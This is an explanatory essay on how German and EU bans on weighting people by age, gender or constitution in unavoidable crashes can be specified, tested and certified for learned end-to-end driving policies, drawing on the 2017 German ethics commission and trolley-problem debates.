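# Turning ethics commission rulings into verifiable constraints on learned driving policies

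## How driving software is built and approved

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, so that nobody in the car has to drive or supervise. The driverless taxis in several American cities are the best-known examples. Such a vehicle can face a situation where every available manoeuvre puts someone at risk. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that the vehicle must not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution in these situations. German and EU law now contain versions of that ban.

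Programmers increasingly train neural networks to drive instead of writing the rules of driving by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. A network that turns sensor data, or a description of the scene, into a planned path or into steering and braking is called a learned driving policy. An inspector could check hand-written rules for compliance largely by reading the source code, but can't rely on that method for a learned policy.

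### One pedestrian, two kinds of software

Suppose a woman of about eighty steps out between two parked cars, 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. In a modular stack, the traditional design, four separate programs process the situation in turn.

The first stage, perception, turns camera images, radar returns and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects. A pedestrian becomes an entry such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, moving left at 0.8 metres per second". The pedestrian's age can already matter here. The designers may have given the entry an extra field for "child" or "older adult". Or the detector, usually a neural network itself, may detect some kinds of body later than others, leaving the car less distance to brake even though nobody wrote a rule about age.

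Prediction then estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. Position and speed provide much of the information for this estimate, but a predictor that also receives image data may learn that stooped people walk slowly and small people sometimes run.

Planning generates candidate manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest cost. Much simplified, the cost of a manoeuvre *m* is

$$C(m) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(m) \, s_i(m) + c(m)$$

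where *pᵢ(m)* is the probability that the manoeuvre ends in a collision with person *i*, *sᵢ(m)* the severity of the injury to expect, *wᵢ* the weight that person receives, and *c(m)* everything else, such as delay or harsh braking. Age enters openly if a programmer makes *wᵢ* depend on it. It can also enter through *sᵢ*. An injury model that predicts worse injuries for older bodies will, with identical weights for everyone, steer the car away from the old and towards the young.

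Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure. It receives only the path, with no information about people, so their ages cannot influence the driving any further.

An auditor of this stack can inspect the fields of the object list, the inputs of the predictor and the terms of the cost function. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes each module as having a clear objective and failing in relatively interpretable ways. But the interfaces between modules are brittle. Engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the planner may work from a delayed or simplified summary that has lost information the sensors picked up.

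End-to-end learning responds to that problem. In its narrowest form, a single network turns camera pixels into steering commands. The pixels that show the pedestrian also show her grey hair, her stoop and her walking stick. The network converts them into long vectors of numbers, none of which is labelled "age", but it doesn't have to discard the information about her age. The steering commands will depend on that information if using it happened to reduce the error during training.

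Few current systems are purely end-to-end. Guan and colleagues point out that most influential designs keep some intermediate structure, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene or a set of object descriptions, but count as end-to-end because their developers train the parts together for the final driving behaviour. Some developers also train the network on side tasks such as object detection, which makes it more interpretable and robust, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026).

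That is of limited help to an auditor. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company's account of its own software, describes components that exchange explicit objects and "semantic attributes" as well as learned embeddings, which are vectors that a network computes to summarise its input. The planner in such a design is not limited to the object list. It can receive "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" together with a vector that may encode anything visible about the pedestrian, such as age. This is an inference from the architecture, and only measurement could show whether a particular embedding does encode age.

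### How the networks learn

The dominant training method is imitation. Engineers record what human drivers saw and what they did, then adjust the parameters θ of the policy π until its output comes close to the human's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(o),\, a)\,\big]$$

Here *o* is an observation from the recorded data *D*, *a* is the human's action at that moment, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the network's action and the human's. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Guan and colleagues trace it back to ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, and describe two weaknesses. The first is that the same view of a junction can call for a left or a right turn, a problem developers solved by also giving the network the route command. The second, which is harder to fix, is that errors compound. When a car drifts half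 a metre out of its lane, the network receives a view that is rare in recordings of careful human drivers. It has few examples to go on, so it errs again and the car drifts further. The training data for ChauffeurNet, a driving network, included artificial disturbances so that it contained recoveries as well as flawless driving.

Imitation copies habits along with skills. If the recorded drivers leave more room for children than for adults, a network that can see the difference will tend to do the same. That may be desirable in ordinary traffic, but the formula above has no term that separates caution towards someone who might run from a judgement that one life counts for more. Explaining in a conference talk why Tesla gave up its modular design, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving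 systems are more similar than people think*). Teslarati, a news site about the company, reports his view that the network can pick up subtle value judgements from examples of real driving. This complicates a legal ban on certain value judgements, because the network learns them from fleet data and nobody has written them down. Forced choices between two people are also so rare on real roads that the data can contain very few of them, and the policy's behaviour in one would mostly be extrapolated from everyday driving.

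In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties for what happens, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Guan and colleagues find it less dominant than imitation and most useful as a supplement, for interaction with other traffic and for recovery from the policy's own mistakes. Waymo trains its driver this way, with a second set of models, the Critic, to evaluate the driving. With a reward, an auditor again has something to read, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian can be the same number for every pedestrian. But where a learned evaluator or the preferences of human raters supply part of the reward, that part can weight pedestrians differently without the auditor seeing it. Even with a uniform penalty, the policy may handle children worse if the simulator contains few of them.

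### Why reading the code is not enough

In April 2024, Tesla told drivers in an on-screen message, reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, that a single network trained on millions of video clips was "replacing 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for driving on city streets. An inspector could search that code for every variable that describes a person and trace its effect on the brakes.

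The program that runs a neural network is comparatively short and consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which would look the same whether or not the policy treated everyone alike. The policy's behaviour depends on the values of its parameters, each of which affects the response to countless different scenes. Engineers can experiment on the network by changing an input and observing the output, or by searching the internal vectors for traces of a trait, but neither method lets them read the behaviour directly from the network. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the difficulty of understanding how pure end-to-end designs reach decisions as a reason for avoiding them.

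Legal scholarship has reached a similar conclusion. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) starts from Jenna Burrell's three forms of algorithmic opacity: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. It extends them to cover behaviour that emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment. On that view, even someone with full access to the network would be uncertain how it would behave on the road.

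### What is on the road in late 2026

Tesla is the most open about relying on end-to-end learning. Teslarati quotes Elluswamy as writing in October 2025 that in Tesla's system "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the signals training uses to adjust each parameter, so he is claiming that one training process shapes everything from camera to steering wheel. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving software, up 56 percent in a year. Nearly all of this is driver assistance, since the human at the wheel must supervise. The company also reports unsupervised robotaxi rides in six cities in Texas and Florida, and approvals for the supervised version in five European countries, starting with the Netherlands.

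Wayve, a London company, describes its technology as "based on end-to-end AI" in material accompanying its announcement of supervised rides in London with Uber from 3 September (Wayve, 2026). According to a funding announcement on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, the approach dates to 2017 and the software is due in passenger cars from 2027. Mercedes-Benz will fit the software within two years as driver assistance, according to *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026). The Chinese carmaker XPENG advertises an "end-to-end vision-to-action architecture" that converts perception directly into driving decisions.

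Other companies put a second system next to the learned one. NVIDIA supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA with an end-to-end stack that does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that acts as a guardrail. Waymo runs a separate validation layer, which also uses AI, to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's training signal passes through the whole model, so its software is end-to-end in the survey's broad sense, but the company rejects the pure version. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems do not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start.

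Learned policies are already in commercial use, but in most of these cars a human remains responsible for the driving, so a rule about ADSs applies only to the driverless taxis. The same companies intend to move from assistance to full automation with the same kind of software, which makes the question pressing for the other cars too.

### From requirement to certificate

Regulators approve an ADS only for a limited set of circumstances, its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions on place, weather and time of day. A shuttle might have an ODD of one mapped district, in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 50 km/h. Getting from a requirement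 for that shuttle to permission to sell it takes four activities, and the differences between them matter for a ban on weighing people against one another.

A specification states what the system must do, precisely enough that an inspector can tell whether it did. For example, within the ODD, the shuttle must stop short of a pedestrian who comes into view 20 metres ahead. "Drive considerately near pedestrians" is too vague to be a specification, because two inspectors could watch the same run and disagree about whether the shuttle complied.

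Verification, in the strict sense, shows by proof or calculation that the system meets the specification in every case it covers. Suppose the brakes respond within 0.3 seconds of the pedestrian coming into view and then slow the shuttle by at least 8 m/s². The stopping distance from speed *v* is at most

$$d = 0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 8}$$

which at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) comes to 16.2 metres. Since *d* only shrinks at lower speeds, the result holds for the whole permitted range without a single test drive. It also holds only if perception spots the pedestrian in time, and where perception is a neural network that assumption carries most of the difficulty. Engineers often use "verification" more loosely, for any check against a specification, tests included.

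Testing means running the system on chosen cases and recording what happens. A team might pull a dummy out from behind a parked van a hundred times, or vary the dummy's speed and starting point over thousands of simulated runs. A failure is conclusive, but a hundred passes are evidence only about similar cases, and with a learned policy it is hard to say which cases are similar. Simulation results also depend on whether other road users react to the car. They do in a closed-loop simulation but not in a replay of recorded traffic, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video.

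Certification is a formal decision, based on all this evidence, that a product meets the legal requirements. An authority can certify the shuttle's ADS whether the evidence consists of proofs, tests or documents. Type approval is certification by an authority before sale, and it covers every vehicle of the type. Under the European Commission's regulation, the manufacturer submits, among other things, its specifications, its acceptance criteria, an outline of the software architecture and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". For the last item, a manufacturer can supply the rules of a hand-written planner, but can describe little more than how a learned policy was trained.

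The regulation also sets a general safety standard, based on aggregate risk. A risk is "unreasonable" if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. A system could meet this standard and still spread the remaining risk unevenly between young and old, so a ban on weighting has to be a separate requirement with its own evidence.

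The United States has no such approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which is called self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then tests vehicles it has bought, investigates defects and can order recalls. States add conditions for operating on their roads. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area, for example, runs under a California permit with a safety driver on board. A European authority can therefore ask for evidence of equal treatment before the first vehicle reaches a customer, while an American authority would first need a federal standard that requires it, or would have to wait until the vehicles are on the road and then argue that they are defective.

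## What the rulings forbid and how the law restates them

Germany's transport minister appointed the ethics commission, which first met in September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, executives of Daimler and Volkswagen, and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. In June 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules with a commentary. The rules are advice to government and bind manufacturers only as far as a legislature has turned them into law. Legislators in Berlin and Brussels both changed the wording.

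### The commission's rules on unavoidable harm

Under Rule 7, if danger remains after every technical precaution, human life has top priority, and the system must accept damage to property or animals where that prevents injury to a person. The commission recognized that following this ranking could harm people it doesn't account for, for example if the damaged property were a road tanker that spills its oil or part of a big city's power grid. The members adopted it anyway because they expected it to do the most good in most cases and because engineers can implement it.

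The commission offers no ranking for choices between one human life and another. Under rule 8, such decisions depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". The commission bases this on criminal law, under which a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but a court reviewing the circumstances afterwards may find the driver not culpable. A programmer would have to turn that judgement of a single past event into a general instruction for future events, and the commission doubts that anyone can.

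The commentary adds a second objection, using the example of a car on a hillside road with several children playing in front of it. A human driver can choose to go over the cliff or risk killing the children. In an automated car, "the programmer or the self-learning machine" would make that choice, and even if it were the right one, somebody else would be deciding whether the driver dies.

Rule 9 contains the weighting ban, along with three other statements that the later laws treat very differently. In unavoidable accidents, it prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", and names age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting, which means sacrificing one person to save others. It allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Finally, it forbids those who take part in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing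 people who do not. Although rule 8 denies that anyone can program a dilemma properly, rule 9 is still useful because it excludes some of the wrong answers a programmer could write.

Rule 18 applies only to self-learning systems, which keep changing while the car is in use. The commission distinguishes them from learning systems, which developers train before delivery. Self-learning systems must meet the safety requirements for vehicle control and must not undermine the other rules. The commentary advises keeping them away from safety-critical functions until there is enough certainty that they can judge situations correctly. The rule also proposes a central catalogue of test scenarios. A driving policy whose parameters the developer fixes before delivery is a learning system in the commission's terms, so rule 18 does not apply to it, although rule 9 does, as it does to any other software.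 The commission's members knew about end-to-end deep learning, which one of their illustrations shows as a way to build up knowledge of critical driving functions.

### From human dignity to a ban on offsetting

The argument behind rule 9 starts from Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees human dignity. A person is a subject, and nobody may reduce a person to an instrument for other people's purposes. Law usually weighs one interest against another, but the commission holds that a constitutional state treats a few acts, such as torturing prisoners, as wrong regardless of their consequences.

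The next premise is that sacrificing innocent people to save others is one of those acts. The commission relies on a February 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of the Aviation Security Act. That part would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner to protect people on the ground. The court reasoned that the state would have been using the innocent people on board merely as instruments to save others. The commission concedes that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute this position, but thinks lawmakers should follow it.

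The ban on offsetting follows from these two premises. The ban on distinguishing by age or gender also needs the premise that every life is worth the same, which the commission hardly argues for. In the section with "No selection of humans" in its heading, the commission discusses numbers of victims but never age or gender. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, the legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2020) states the missing premise and worries that, if dignity implies that all people are equal in worth, a state that permits algorithmic decisions over life and death could appear to approve of unequal worth. This worry goes beyond rule 9 because it could count against any programmed choice between people, not only one that uses their age.

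The commission then allows for an exception. In the airliner case, the victims were identifiable when the decision was made, whereas a programmer works from a forecast, months or years before anyone knows who will be in the road. The commission argues that software that minimises the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Such software would have been in the interest even of the people it later sacrifices, at a time when they could not yet know who they would be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers the risk of infection for everyone.

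The condition is stricter than it may look. Let *rᵢ* be person *i*'s risk of being hit by a car that does not count victims, and *r′ᵢ* the risk from a car that does. A policy can reduce the total number of victims and still fail the test, because the commission asks for

$$r_i - r'_i = d > 0 \quad \text{for every person } i$$

with the same reduction *d* for all. (One could also read "equal measure" as an equal percentage.) Take a car that must hit either one pedestrian or a group of three, and assume that a collision kills everyone in its path. If the car picks at random, each of the four people has a one in two chance of dying. If it minimises victims, the lone pedestrian dies and the other three live. For somebody who is equally likely to be any of the four, the risk falls from one in two to one in four, and the condition holds. For somebody who always walks alone, it rises from one in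 two to certainty. If older people walk alone more often than schoolchildren do, a rule that counts only heads will shift risk onto the old.

Vaccination does not raise this problem in the same way, because the doctor does not select who suffers the side effect. A car that minimises victims chooses who is harmed, and some people meet its criterion more often than others. The exception therefore depends on an empirical claim about who walks where and with whom, and the commission gives no evidence for that claim.

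The exception does little to justify weighing people by age. In a choice between one child and one adult, one person dies either way, so sparing the child does not reduce the number of deaths and only moves the risk from one age group to another. Frailty is a harder case. A car that steers towards the person more likely to survive would reduce the number of deaths, which the commission may accept, but it would do so by distinguishing people by physical constitution, which rule 9 strictly prohibits. The injury term *sᵢ* in a conventional planner's cost formula creates this conflict, and the commentary does not resolve it.

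### Where the members could not agree

Despite this exception, the commission refuses to conclude that lives may be weighed against each other in an actual emergency. It classes the killing or serious injury of people by autonomous vehicles as "wrong without exception" and says that nobody has a duty of solidarity to die for others, even if they cannot be saved any other way.

The ban on offsetting victims and the permission to minimise their number are hard to reconcile in software. Writing a program that minimises victims may be acceptable, but a car running that program steers into one person to spare three. If that counts as offsetting, the permission is useless, and if it doesn't, the ban forbids little.

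One possible answer depends on who was already in danger. Steering into a bystander on the pavement to save three people on the road brings a new person into the accident, much as shooting down the airliner would kill its passengers to save people elsewhere. If the car will hit someone whatever it does, it brings in no new person. The commission leans toward this distinction when it says that a different decision may be right if several lives are already imminently threatened, and that it would then seem reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest people. But the members did not reach a consensus on this point. They reported that they had not brought the discussion to a satisfactory end, and recommended further studies. Engineers therefore have no answer for the case that most needs one, in which a car has several people in front of it and no free path.

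The passenger's position is also unsettled. The commission would not require people in a car to give up their lives for others, so protecting the occupants does not automatically come second. But people involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not, and neither rule 9 nor its commentary defines who is uninvolved. A pedestrian on the pavement probably counts as uninvolved, but the status of the woman of about eighty who steps out between two parked cars depends on whether crossing a street means taking part in the risks of traffic.

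The commission uses airbags to explain how manufacturers could sell automated vehicles even if every death the vehicles cause is a wrong. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. Manufacturers of automated vehicles would have the same duty. The ban on personal features makes no allowance for reasonable effort.

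### The German Road Traffic Act

The German government brought the ban before parliament in March 2021, in the bill that opened public roads to driverless vehicles within approved areas. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Subsection 2, number 2, requires an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must provide for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics). The clause is worded the same in the current text of the Act, the Bundesministerium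 der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026.

The word "further" refers back to the ranking of interests: the system weighs life above property and must do no weighing beyond that. The Act lists no characteristics. The federal government mentions age, gender and physical or mental constitution in its reasons for the bill, but only as examples, introduced by *etwa* ("such as"). Other traits, such as skin colour, would fall under the Act if they count as personal characteristics, whereas the commission's list in brackets could be read as complete.

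In other respects the Act is narrower than rule 9. The commission's ban covers every unavoidable accident, while the Act's applies only when human life is in danger. If a slow shuttle can't avoid breaking the ankle of one of two people, and neither person's life is in danger, rule 9 forbids it to choose by age, but the Act, read literally, does not. "Weighting" is also narrower than "distinction", because a system that recognises that someone is a child has made a distinction but has not yet given anyone more or less weight.

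The Act does not contain the ban on offsetting. The government's reasons for the clause cite the commission's rule 7 by number and repeat the list of features from rule 9, but leave out the sentence about offsetting that follows the list. This omission does not make offsetting lawful, because the government itself states that any statutory rule on dilemmas must satisfy the guarantee of dignity and the right to life, and the judgment of 2006 still stands. But an engineer who reads only the Act will find nothing in it against counting victims, and some encouragement to do so in the duty to reduce harm.

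Number 5 of the same subsection retains the protection of uninvolved people for manoeuvres proposed by a remote human supervisor. The vehicle must refuse such a manoeuvre if it would endanger people, whether they are taking part in traffic or uninvolved. Parliament set no corresponding rule for manoeuvres the vehicle chooses itself.

These rules apply to driverless vehicles in an approved area. Section 1a of the Act, which governs automated functions that a driver can override at any time, contains no weighting ban. An EU type approval can replace the German operating permit, but the conditions of section 1e are cumulative, so a vehicle with EU approval must still meet the German requirements when it drives in Germany.

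### How the clause reached EU law

The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, states the ban in point 2.1.1.1 of Annex II, which says an ADS "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The ban applies "in the event of an unavoidable alternative risk to human life". "Alternative risk" is odd in English but clear in German, where *alternativ* here means that the risk falls on one person or on another and the vehicle cannot spare both. The verb "provide for" matches the German *vorsehen*. Apart from omitting the word "further", the EU clause is close to a literal translation, so the German Act or its bill was very probably the model.

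The weighting clause seems to have been a late addition to the EU regulation. It is absent from the performance requirements in an earlier draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), a working version from July 2021 with comments from governments and industry in its margins. The closest provision required the vehicle to avoid any crash that it could "safely" avoid without causing a second one. Germany asked what "safely" meant and suggested clear criteria instead. CITA, an association of vehicle inspection bodies, asked whether the provision was an exception to the priority that the draft gave to the safety of all road users. The reply in the margin was that the provision was about not causing one accident by preventing another.

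The shuttle manufacturer Navya came closest to the commission's question. It described a vehicle that cannot brake for a pedestrian without risking a collision from behind, noted that the pedestrian would suffer more, and asked how anyone would evaluate the requirement. The final Annex II drops the sentence on collisions. In its place, just before the requirement to return to stable motion, point 2.1.2 states that the avoidance strategy "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account. This resembles an answer to Navya, but nothing in the drafts shows that it was one.

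The drafting went on for another year. In November 2021 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) was still asking for changes to the recitals, and ETSC's *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems* (2022) shows that the European Commission had published a further draft by May 2022. The weighting clause therefore entered the performance requirements between July 2021 and August 2022, after the German government had put its own version before parliament. The original regulation covers three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking. In 2026 the European Commission (2026) amended the regulation, among other things to redefine automated valet parking.

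The table sets the rules of 2017 beside the German Act and the EU regulation as adopted in 2022.

| Matter | Commission's rules | German Act, section 1e(2) | EU regulation, Annex II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of human life | Before property and animals | Highest among legal interests; no mention of animals | Highest priority (1.1.2(d)) |
| When the weighting ban applies | Any unavoidable accident | Unavoidable danger to one life or another | The same (2.1.1.1) |
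| What the ban covers | "Any distinction" | "Further weighting" | "Any weighting" |
| Characteristics | Age, gender, physical or mental constitution | None listed; the same ones as examples in the bill's reasons | None listed |
| Offsetting | Prohibited | Dropped | Dropped |
| Fewer victims overall | Programming for it may be justifiable | General duty to reduce harm | Duty to minimise safety risks (2.1.1) |
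| Uninvolved people | Must not be sacrificed | Protected only against manoeuvres that a supervisor proposes | Lives outside the vehicle not subordinate to lives inside (2.1.1.2) |
| Vulnerability | As little risk as possible to vulnerable road users (rule 5) | Not mentioned | Should be taken into account (2.1.2) |
| Self-learning software | Must not undermine the rules | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

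The EU rule in point 2.1.1.2 protects uninvolved people less than the commission's ruling does. A car that chose at random between its passenger and a person on the pavement would comply with the EU rule, because it would not subordinate the outsider's life to the passenger's. But it would sacrifice an uninvolved person half the time, which the commission forbids.

### A ban on weights for a network that has none

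In a hand-written planner, somebody sets the weight *wᵢ* that each person receives, but a policy that learned to drive from recordings contains no such number. Suppose a car with a learned policy must hit one of two people who are at the same distance and moving at the same speed, and tests show that it always steers into the eighty-year-old and spares the thirty-year-old. Nobody at the manufacturer wanted this or knew about it. It isn't obvious whether this ADS "provides for" a weighting.

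The clause can be read as a rule about design, because to provide for something is to arrange for it, and nobody arranged for this. The history of the German text supports that reading. The Bundesregierung justified a general rule as a framework for "Programmierungsparameter" (programming parameters) and wrote of sequences programmed in advance. The European Commission had similar software in mind in July 2021, when it asked manufacturers in a draft to list every input variable and describe "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". An engineer can do that for a planner with a dozen inputs, but hardly for a network that takes in millions of pixels.

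Under the design reading, the car in the example is lawful. So is every policy trained purely by imitation, no matter how it treats old people, as long as nobody builds a preference into the data or the training objective. A manufacturer that wrote explicit weights an inspector could read would face more legal risk than one that avoided finding out how its network behaves. It is hard to believe any legislature wanted this.

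The alternative is to read the clause as a rule about behaviour. On this view, the ADS weights people by age if its choice of whom to endanger depends on their age, regardless of which part of the software creates that dependence. The grammar supports this reading more than the drafting history does. The ban applies to the ADS, not its programmers, and the European Commission defines an ADS as hardware and software together, which includes the parameters of a trained network. The Commission also placed the clause in an annex of "performance requirements", among duties to detect obstacles and brake for them, which a system meets by how it behaves on the road. The clause's purpose also supports this reading, because if choosing victims by age violates their dignity, it does so whether the preference was programmed or learned from recorded journeys. The German commission, at least, did not distinguish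 between the two when it wrote of the programmer or the self-learning machine deciding in the hillside road case.

The behaviour reading has a serious drawback, because a network has more possible inputs than anyone could test and a single failure would be a breach. The law limits the duty to avoid collisions to "reasonably foreseeable" ones but puts no such limit on the weighting ban, so one scene in which a change of age alone tips the decision would be enough. A manufacturer could reply that the law cannot demand what no one can demonstrate. That is a good argument for adding a standard of proof to the clause, but a poor one for the design reading, under which cars could still act on the preference because it would not count as a weighting.

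The ban covers weighting "on the basis of" a characteristic, so a car breaks it only if that characteristic influences its choice. Unequal harm between groups is not enough. If older pedestrians are hit more often because they need longer to cross, the car has not weighted anyone by age, although the result may be unfair and other law may address it.

An expert group that advised the European Commission two years before the regulation was mainly concerned with outcomes. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), it recommended that vehicles behave differently around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users where necessary to give them the same protection as everyone else. The group thought exact rules for unavoidable crashes might be impossible. It would accept a vehicle's behaviour in a crash if it emerged from how the vehicle distributes risk in all its driving,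 and if that distribution served both safety and equality between categories of road users. The group also wanted audits of the algorithms and safeguards against discrimination in who gets served. An authority could check much of this against accident statistics without examining what a network computes. But the experts compared categories such as cyclists and car occupants, not the young and the old, so a fleet that protects cyclists as a group could pass their test and still favour younger cyclists. The vulnerability sentence in point 2.1.2 is close to their approach, while the weighting clause follows the German one.

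On any of these readings, the EU clause cannot forbid the vehicle from detecting personal characteristics. The European Commission lists wheelchair users among the road users that an ADS may have to detect and respond to, though the corresponding list in the July 2021 draft did not include them. A vehicle that recognises a wheelchair has information about its user's physical constitution. Under the behaviour reading, the vehicle may slow down earlier for that person, because point 2.1.1.1 governs only the forced choice between lives, but it may not let the disability decide that choice.

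The two readings differ least once the manufacturer has evidence. A company that finds the preference for younger people in its own tests and ships the software unchanged can no longer say that nobody arranged it. Even on the design reading, the company has arguably provided for the weighting by leaving it in. The German Act makes such evidence more important, because the manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e(2), including the weighting ban. A company that has never run the tests can sign that declaration in good faith only if the ban concerns design.

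## Whether the unavoidable accident is the right case to regulate

The weighting ban in German and EU law applies only when a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another. The German commission equated this situation with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that philosophers have argued about since 1967. Many automated driving researchers think such cases are too rare and artificial to guide design. If they are right, the ban hardly ever applies, and other design choices largely determine who gets hurt in traffic.

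### From the trolley to the car

In the simplest trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people stuck on the track. A bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think the bystander may do this. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think that would be wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point out that some philosophers use "trolley problem" to mean the puzzle of explaining why these judgments differ. In writing about cars, the term usually means just one forced choice.

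Nyholm and Smids reject the comparison between trolley problems and self-driving cars, but they explain clearly why manufacturers might have to decide in advance how a car should respond to an unavoidable accident. In their example, a self-driving car is carrying five passengers when a heavy truck leaves its lane and comes straight at it. The car can take the impact, which would kill all five, or swerve onto the pavement and kill an elderly pedestrian. The passengers have no time to take over. The car's design determines which it does, so a company that ignores the question gives up control it could have had over who dies.

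One carmaker did try to answer in 2016, when Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* magazine, "Save the one in the car." *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) reports that the company later retracted this, saying that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. That explained why the company could not announce a preference, but not what the car would do.

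Critics have disputed all four premises of the argument for settling such choices in advance: that the cases happen on real roads, that the vehicle can recognise them, that it can accurately predict what each manoeuvre would lead to, and that it chooses by following a rule somebody wrote.

### How often a car has a choice

A trolley case requires a collision that nobody can prevent and a driver with enough control to choose the victim. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, suspects that these conditions rarely occur together. If a car's brakes have failed, its steering may have failed too. A working car at low speed can steer into either a pedestrian or a wall, but hitting the pedestrian might kill them while hitting the wall would only injure the passenger, so the two harms are not comparable. At a speed where hitting the wall would kill the passenger, there may be no time to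 choose. Himmelreich presents this only as a worry because it depends on engineering facts.

A rough calculation supplies some of those facts. Take the woman of about eighty who steps out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and give the car the shuttle's brakes, with which it can stop within 16.2 metres. Suppose that it starts to swerve after 0.3 seconds, that its tyres can push it sideways at 8 m/s², and that it must move 1.15 metres to miss her, which is half its own width plus half of hers. The distance it needs for that is

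$$d_{\text{swerve}} = v\left(0.3 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 1.15}{8}}\right)$$

or 11.6 metres at 50 km/h. If she appears more than 16.2 metres away, the car can stop. If she appears less than 11.6 metres away, it will hit her whatever it does. Only in the 4.6 metres between does it have a choice between hitting her and steering towards somebody else, and even there, braking in a straight line would bring the impact speed down to 31 km/h or less.

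So Himmelreich's suspicion looks sound for city streets. It looks weaker for fast roads, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed and swerving distance only in proportion to it. At 100 km/h the car needs 57 metres to stop and 23 to swerve, which leaves a gap of more than 30 metres in which it can swerve but not stop. Real cars cannot steer as abruptly as this sketch assumes, so the true gaps are narrower, but they exist. An authority could remove most of them by approving an ADS only for low speeds. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving recommended something similar in its rule 5, which lists restricting vehicles to controllable traffic environments among the ways to prevent dilemmas.

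Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from vehicle dynamics that the best emergency stop is the right response to all these hypothetical cases. This is plausible partly because tyres have limited grip, so a car that uses it for steering has less left for braking. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on moral grounds for a similar policy, that a car should not swerve to avoid someone unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He thinks this follows even if one would divert the trolley.

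A car that always braked in its lane would never select a victim by age during the emergency, so it would comply with the weighting ban without any information about people. However, it would sometimes hit several people when it could have hit one. If that one person is a bystander on the pavement, the German commission's ban on offsetting already forbids hitting them to spare the others.

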